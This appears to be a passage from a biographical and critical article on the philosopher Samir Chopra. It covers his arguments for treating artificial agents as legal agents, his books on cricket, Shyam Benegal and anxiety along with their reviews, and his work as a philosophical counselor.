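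Patrick O'Donnell objected to the second of these ambitions in *Legal Personhood for "Autonomous Artificial Agents"* (2012), which he wrote before reading the book. He held that concepts such as intentionality and moral agency belong to human beings and, to a limited extent, other animals, and that extending them to machines depends on a mistaken picture of the mind as a computer. Chopra told him that he refused to regard human intentionality and morality as "some sort of singularity in the natural order". Their disagreement is about the philosophy of mind. The proposals on contracts and privacy can stand whoever is right, because a court can attribute knowledge to a company without deciding what knowledge is in a human being.

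Deborah DeMott of Duke, whose work on agency Chopra and White had drawn on, called their attempt "lively and ingenious" but doubted that agency doctrine fitted artificial agents exactly. The standard American definition requires two persons who both consent to the relationship, whereas Chopra and White had said in 2004 that the principal's willingness was enough. Chopra defended the fit in his reply to DeMott but also acknowledged during the symposium that the doctrine would need "creative stretching". A blogger who quoted those words in *The Next Time He Runs for President, Mitt Romney Will Say Robots Are People Too* (2012) wanted legislators to act before the courts did, because judges would produce piecemeal and conflicting decisions.

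Kerr, whose earlier work the 2004 paper had disputed, thought the book relied too much on old legal categories and that artificial agents might need entirely new ones. He also thought that gradual development of the common law was the best way to proceed, so Chopra saw little disagreement between them. Chopra described the book as a first attempt to adapt existing doctrine, and said he might concede that its title was misleading if readers had expected a comprehensive theory.

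### The Nation essay and later work

In 2014 Chopra presented the argument about privacy to general readers in *Computer Programs Are People, Too*, an essay for The Nation. Federal prosecutors had used the Google defense in 1995, when programs scanned email at Harvard to find hackers, and the National Security Agency had used it in 2013. Chopra argued that existing laws were strong enough if courts treated such programs as legal agents. Google's scanning would then be an interception under the US Wiretap Act, and Google could not disown what its program had learned.

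In the essay, Chopra proposes legal agency, but he also refers to "program personhood" and invites readers to "treat programs as people too". This blurs the distinction he had accused his critics of missing. His legal conclusion is also premature, because the Wiretap Act generally permits an interception if one party has consented. Even if Google knew what the messages contained, a court would still have to decide whether its users had agreed to the scanning.

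Drug-sniffing dogs raise another difficulty, because they show that gaining knowledge through a nonhuman helper does not always violate privacy. In Illinois v. Caballes (2005), the US Supreme Court allowed police to have a dog sniff a lawfully stopped car without any particular reason to suspect drugs. The police learn what the dog detects, but the court reasoned that the sniff is not a search because it reveals only something nobody has a right to possess. A government could say the same of a program that reports only illegal files. This reasoning does not support the Google defense, however, because a program that scans all of a person's email also learns about lawful and private matters.

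Lawyers now face the question with programs that can take over a user's computer to carry out tasks. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) use agency law to identify the problems such programs may cause and ask how computer science can solve them. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) conclude that attributing an AI system's acts through agency serves the practical purposes of personhood without implying that the system has moral standing. Chopra and White had reached a similar conclusion about contracts in 2004. Their prediction about personhood remains more controversial. The essay *Tool or Colleague?*, which argues against personhood for AI, quotes their remark about chauvinism and describes their position as stronger than that of Lawrence Solum, whose 1992 work on the subject they had used.

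## Books on film, cricket and anxiety, and work as a counselor, 2011–2026

Chopra wrote about an even wider range of subjects after he joined the philosophy department, where he rose from associate to full professor, the rank given on Brooklyn College's page *Samir Chopra*. His blog is headed "Refusing to Stick to the Subject". In one post he described the worst kind of listener, and in another he proposed keeping the American flag permanently at half-mast so that staff at schools and parks wouldn't have to lower it every few days. He has written for publications including The Nation, the Los Angeles Review of Books and Jacobin, according to Psyche's *Samir Chopra*.

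Chopra published *Brave New Pitch: The Evolution of Modern Cricket* in 2012, according to LoveReading's *Books By Samir Chopra*. Combined Academic Publishers' *Samir Chopra* lists another cricket book, *Eye on Cricket: Reflections on the Great Game*. He also co-wrote histories of Indian air warfare.

In *Shyam Benegal: Filmmaker and Philosopher* (2021), Chopra wrote about an Indian director whose characters include landless serfs, lower-caste peasants and marginalized women. According to the jacket copy, which Chopra reprinted in *Book Release Announcement* (2021), Benegal used a trio of films to warn middle-class India that a revolt was brewing in the countryside. In other films he made feminist statements through strong female characters, and in others he reworked literary sources. His first feature, *Ankur* (1974), ends with a boy throwing a stone at a landlord's window.

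An endorsement on The Portobello Bookshop's page *Shyam Benegal* credits Chopra with persuading readers to see the films as "philosophy in action". Philosophers disagree about whether a film can do philosophy or can only illustrate ideas that someone must then defend in words. The boy's stone conveys anger at the landlord's power better than a lecture would, but it gives no argument against the view that the landlord is entitled to it. Calling Benegal a philosopher is easier to accept if it means he had a considered view of Indian society and kept returning to it.

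### Why everyone is anxious

After the early deaths of both his parents, Chopra fell into a gloom at 26 that counseling helped him recognize as anxiety, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Anxiety* (2023). He spent five years in therapy. In the WRVO public radio interview *Samir Chopra on the Campbell Conversations*, he said he had gone into therapy thinking that the deaths had made him anxious. He came to believe that he had always been anxious, and that this did not make him very different from anyone else.

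Aeon published his essay "The Usefulness of Dread" in February 2018. A reader finishing six months in rehab thanked him for it in a comment on his blog post *‘The Usefulness Of Dread’ Is Up At Aeon Magazine* (2018), and said that the world seemed livable again. Princeton University Press published his book *Anxiety: A Philosophical Guide* in March 2024. The paperback followed in November 2025, according to Ingram Academic's page for the book.

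Chopra follows Freud in distinguishing anxiety from fear, which has a definite object. In Vox's *The logic of anxiety* (2026), he gave the example of a climber who drives to the mountains with a pit in his stomach. The climber is anxious because he can imagine bad weather or a fall, though nothing is threatening him yet. If his foot slips as he steps across a chasm, he is afraid. The future is a natural object of anxiety because it has not yet taken a definite form.

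His main argument, as he put it to WRVO, starts from the human situation:

1. People live in time and know that their time is limited.
2. They want to know what will happen to them.
3. They have little power to control it.
4. So they will always be anxious.

The first three steps explain why anyone can become anxious. Showing that everyone will requires another premise, that people care about things the future may take away. Chopra believes this too, since he says that what scares him most is what matters most to him. With that premise the argument is plausible, but it does not establish how anxious people have to be, because someone who worries a little before a journey and someone who cannot leave the house are both mortal and curious, and both have limited control.

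Chopra compares the anxious person to a traveler in the mountains who has to spend the night in a hut with a hole in its roof. The traveler has nowhere else to go and nothing to mend the roof with, and so can only live with the hole and perhaps look at the stars through it. Similarly, Chopra thinks people can stop being anxious about being anxious, even if the original anxiety remains.

He also thinks anxiety is useful because it drives people to investigate what they do not understand, a point he takes from Thomas Hobbes, and can teach them about themselves. In an excerpt from *Anxiety* republished in 2026, he describes procrastinating and doubting every word while writing the book, and concludes that writing must matter a great deal to him. This reasoning works well for anxiety about one's work or children, but panicking in elevators may teach someone nothing about what they value.

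### Four explanations

The book draws on four traditions. From Buddhism it takes *dukkha*, usually translated as suffering or dissatisfaction. Chopra interprets this as a discomfort that comes from failing to face the facts of existence. People think of themselves as lasting, separate selves and so fear aging, loss and death. The Buddha taught that the self is a changing bundle of perceptions and thoughts, with nothing permanent underneath. Someone who comes to see this through meditation and mindfulness has less reason for those fears.

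Existentialists such as Søren Kierkegaard and Jean-Paul Sartre trace anxiety to freedom. People know they must choose how to live, but they have no script for choosing correctly. Chopra borrows Jorge Luis Borges's image of a garden of forking paths, where each turn closes off others. He applies it to the midlife crisis, in which people ask whether they have lived the right life. He answers that there was no right life to miss, so the freedom that makes people anxious also gives them some comfort. He also takes from the theologian Paul Tillich the idea that simply facing each day requires courage.

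Freud changed his mind about anxiety more than once. He first thought that repressed desire turned into anxiety, and later that anxiety came first and led people to repress. Chopra emphasizes Freud's later idea that anxiety is the fear of suffering an early loss again, such as the loss of a parent's unconditional love. Not being invited to a friend's birthday party may hurt because it recalls that loss. While writing the book, Chopra took this further and came to believe that the fear of death is really the fear of losing the people we love and who love us. That seems true of many people, but someone with no close ties can still be afraid to die.

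The fourth tradition is critical theory, which looks for the social causes of people's troubles. Chopra uses Karl Marx and Herbert Marcuse to argue that people are also anxious because they live in a world built on other people's terms. They may not know whether they can pay next week's rent or a medical bill. Even those who can pay are told what a successful life looks like, and on social media they see their friends apparently living it. Chopra told WRVO that such pressures make love and acceptance seem conditional, which he considers about the worst threat anyone can make to a person.

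### Whether the explanations fit together

Becca Rothfeld raised this question in a Washington Post review, which News India Times republished as *Samir Chopra's guide to anxiety*. She pointed out that people could be anxious at once because they are mortal, because they are free and because they have little control over their circumstances. But if the wealthy have designed the world, perhaps we are not as free as the existentialists say. She also doubted that anxiety is the same thing as what Marx called alienation, the estrangement of workers who must do as their bosses dictate.

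Chopra reconciles these explanations by treating anxiety about existence as universal and arguing that social conditions make it worse or give it a particular form. He writes that people would have existential anxiety even if they secured every material gain. This view is consistent and accounts for the anxiety of the rich. But it gives social conditions a smaller role than Marx and Marcuse would have accepted, because they thought a different society could end alienation.

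Chopra's use of Buddhism raises a similar difficulty, because traditional Buddhist teaching holds that *dukkha* can cease and that the path is meant to end it. According to *The consolations of philosophy* (Open Forum, 2025), a review by Oscar Davis first published in The Conversation, Chopra takes the Buddhist method to be making room for anxiety. Chopra therefore keeps the Buddhist account of *dukkha* but gives up much of the promise that it can end. He also writes that he would not recognize himself without his anxiety. A Buddhist might reply that this attachment to being a particular anxious person is part of the problem, although Chopra calls the self "a bundle of anxieties" and does not think it is fixed.

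The differences have practical consequences. Accepting anxiety about death is realistic, but a tenant who accepts anxiety about an illegal eviction may lose a home that a lawyer could have saved. Chopra recommends a mixture of acceptance, activism and contemplation, and his story of the hut allows for repairing the roof if one has the materials. It is hard to tell which anxieties one could do something about, and the four traditions differ on this.

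### Medication

In the Aeon essay, which Mad in America's *The Usefulness of Dread* quotes, Chopra wrote that medication might be necessary when anxiety becomes "neurotic and crippling", but that people should not medicate it out of existence. He worries that doctors diagnose anxiety too quickly and treat normal reactions to life, or to a demanding society, as illness. His example is a person who wants to sit all day looking at trees and throwing stones into a pond. Others would call this person lazy or unmotivated, which is a judgment about how people ought to live, not a medical finding.

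He also says that people who take psychiatric drugs often find parts of their personality missing. That is a reason for caution, but some people feel more like themselves once a drug has reduced their anxiety. Even if anxiety is a normal part of life, people may still have reason to treat it, just as many women choose to relieve the normal pain of childbirth. Chopra conceded to WRVO that nobody in the middle of a panic attack would go looking for his book. For someone who often has such attacks, medication may make the reflection he recommends possible.

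Publishers Weekly praised his clear explanations but thought his skepticism about psychiatric drugs sometimes took the book off track. Choice was more favorable, calling his view of medication "critical yet not unsympathetic" in a review quoted by the bookseller Akademika.

### Other reviews

Most reviewers recommended *Anxiety* as an introduction. Rothfeld called it wise, "if sometimes circumlocutory", and preferred it to the self-help books it criticizes, though she found some of the summaries rushed. In the Wall Street Journal, Julian Baggini agreed with Chopra that mental health does not require freedom from anxiety. But he also complained, in an extract on Book Marks, that Chopra interprets everything through anxiety and so exaggerates its importance or "sees it where it is not". Davis similarly objected that the book conflates anxiety with estrangement, wonder, alienation and sorrow.

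This is the most serious criticism, because the more the word "anxiety" covers, the easier it is to defend the claim that anxiety is universal. Chopra admits that the boundaries are fuzzy and says that distinguishing anxiety from fear is enough to start with. But that distinction does not separate anxiety from sorrow or alienation, and the chapters on Buddhism and Marx depend on its connections to them.

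The harshest review came from Ilina Jha, culture editor of the student newspaper Redbrick, who has obsessive compulsive disorder and an anxiety disorder. In *Book Review*, Jha found little practical advice in the book and nothing she could not have learned from a well-informed podcast. She also objected that its thinkers are all men and, except for the Buddha, white, and that it neglects anxieties caused by racism and sexism. The book does discuss at least one other Asian thinker, the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi, but this does not answer her main point, since Chopra's examples of social pressure are mostly about money and success.

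Chopra also co-edited *The Moral Psychology of Anxiety*, a more academic collection. According to his website, its chapters draw on philosophy, psychology, clinical medicine and history to examine the causes, consequences and value of anxiety.

### Philosophical counseling

Chopra had retired from CUNY by January 2025, when Davis's review called him professor emeritus. APPA gives him the same title but doesn't say when he retired. He now works as a philosophical counselor and still speaks about anxiety, including at an online Plato's Academy Centre event in March 2026.

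In *Philosophy enables us to live a meaningful life*, Chopra describes counseling as a directed dialogue with a sympathetic partner. A client brings a problem, perhaps about work, a relationship or grief, and the two try to discover what the client believes and values, and what would follow from taking those values seriously. Chopra says he does not impose a way of thinking. He usually meets clients online for an hour at a time and charges $175, or less for those who cannot afford it. Health insurance usually does not cover the sessions. He also works with couples, families and companies.

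Two American associations certify philosophical counselors. The older one, the National Philosophical Counseling Association (NPCA), was founded in 1992 under another name, according to Cal Poly Humboldt's *Philosophical Consultant, Counselor or Therapist*. The NPCA distinguishes its members from psychologists by what they examine. If a client says that a failed marriage proves he is worthless, a philosophical counselor asks whether the conclusion follows, while a psychologist might look for the causes of that belief and consider a diagnosis.

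Chopra's certificate comes from the other association, APPA. APPA's *Certification Standards* require candidates to have at least a master's degree in philosophy or to have finished everything but the dissertation for a doctorate. Fellows, a higher category, need a doctorate. Candidates must also know something of psychopathology and have some experience or training in personal counseling. Those with primary certification practice under supervision. To qualify for full certification, they can either submit at least ten cases over a year or more or complete a one-year internship, and then take an advanced course.

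Borjesson, a member of APPA, thinks the public may misunderstand what this training provides. In *Philosophical Counseling vs. Therapy*, he writes that the certification course lasts three days, requires no background in therapy and does not turn philosophers into therapists. He sees a place for philosophical counseling but considers it confusing, and potentially harmful, to call it therapy.

Chopra comes close to doing so. In a November 2024 lecture, *Philosophical Counseling: Philosophy as Psychotherapy*, he traced "psychotherapy" to Greek words for healing the soul and argued that modern therapists still rely on philosophical ideas. On his website, he says that anyone who has considered therapy to "work through" something is a candidate for philosophical counseling, and he lists depression among the subjects of past sessions. Ancient philosophers did offer their teaching as a remedy for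 suffering, but that does not show that training in philosophy prepares someone to recognize severe depression or a risk of suicide. Borjesson notes that APPA's course teaches counselors to screen their clients, and a client's safety may depend on how well they do it.
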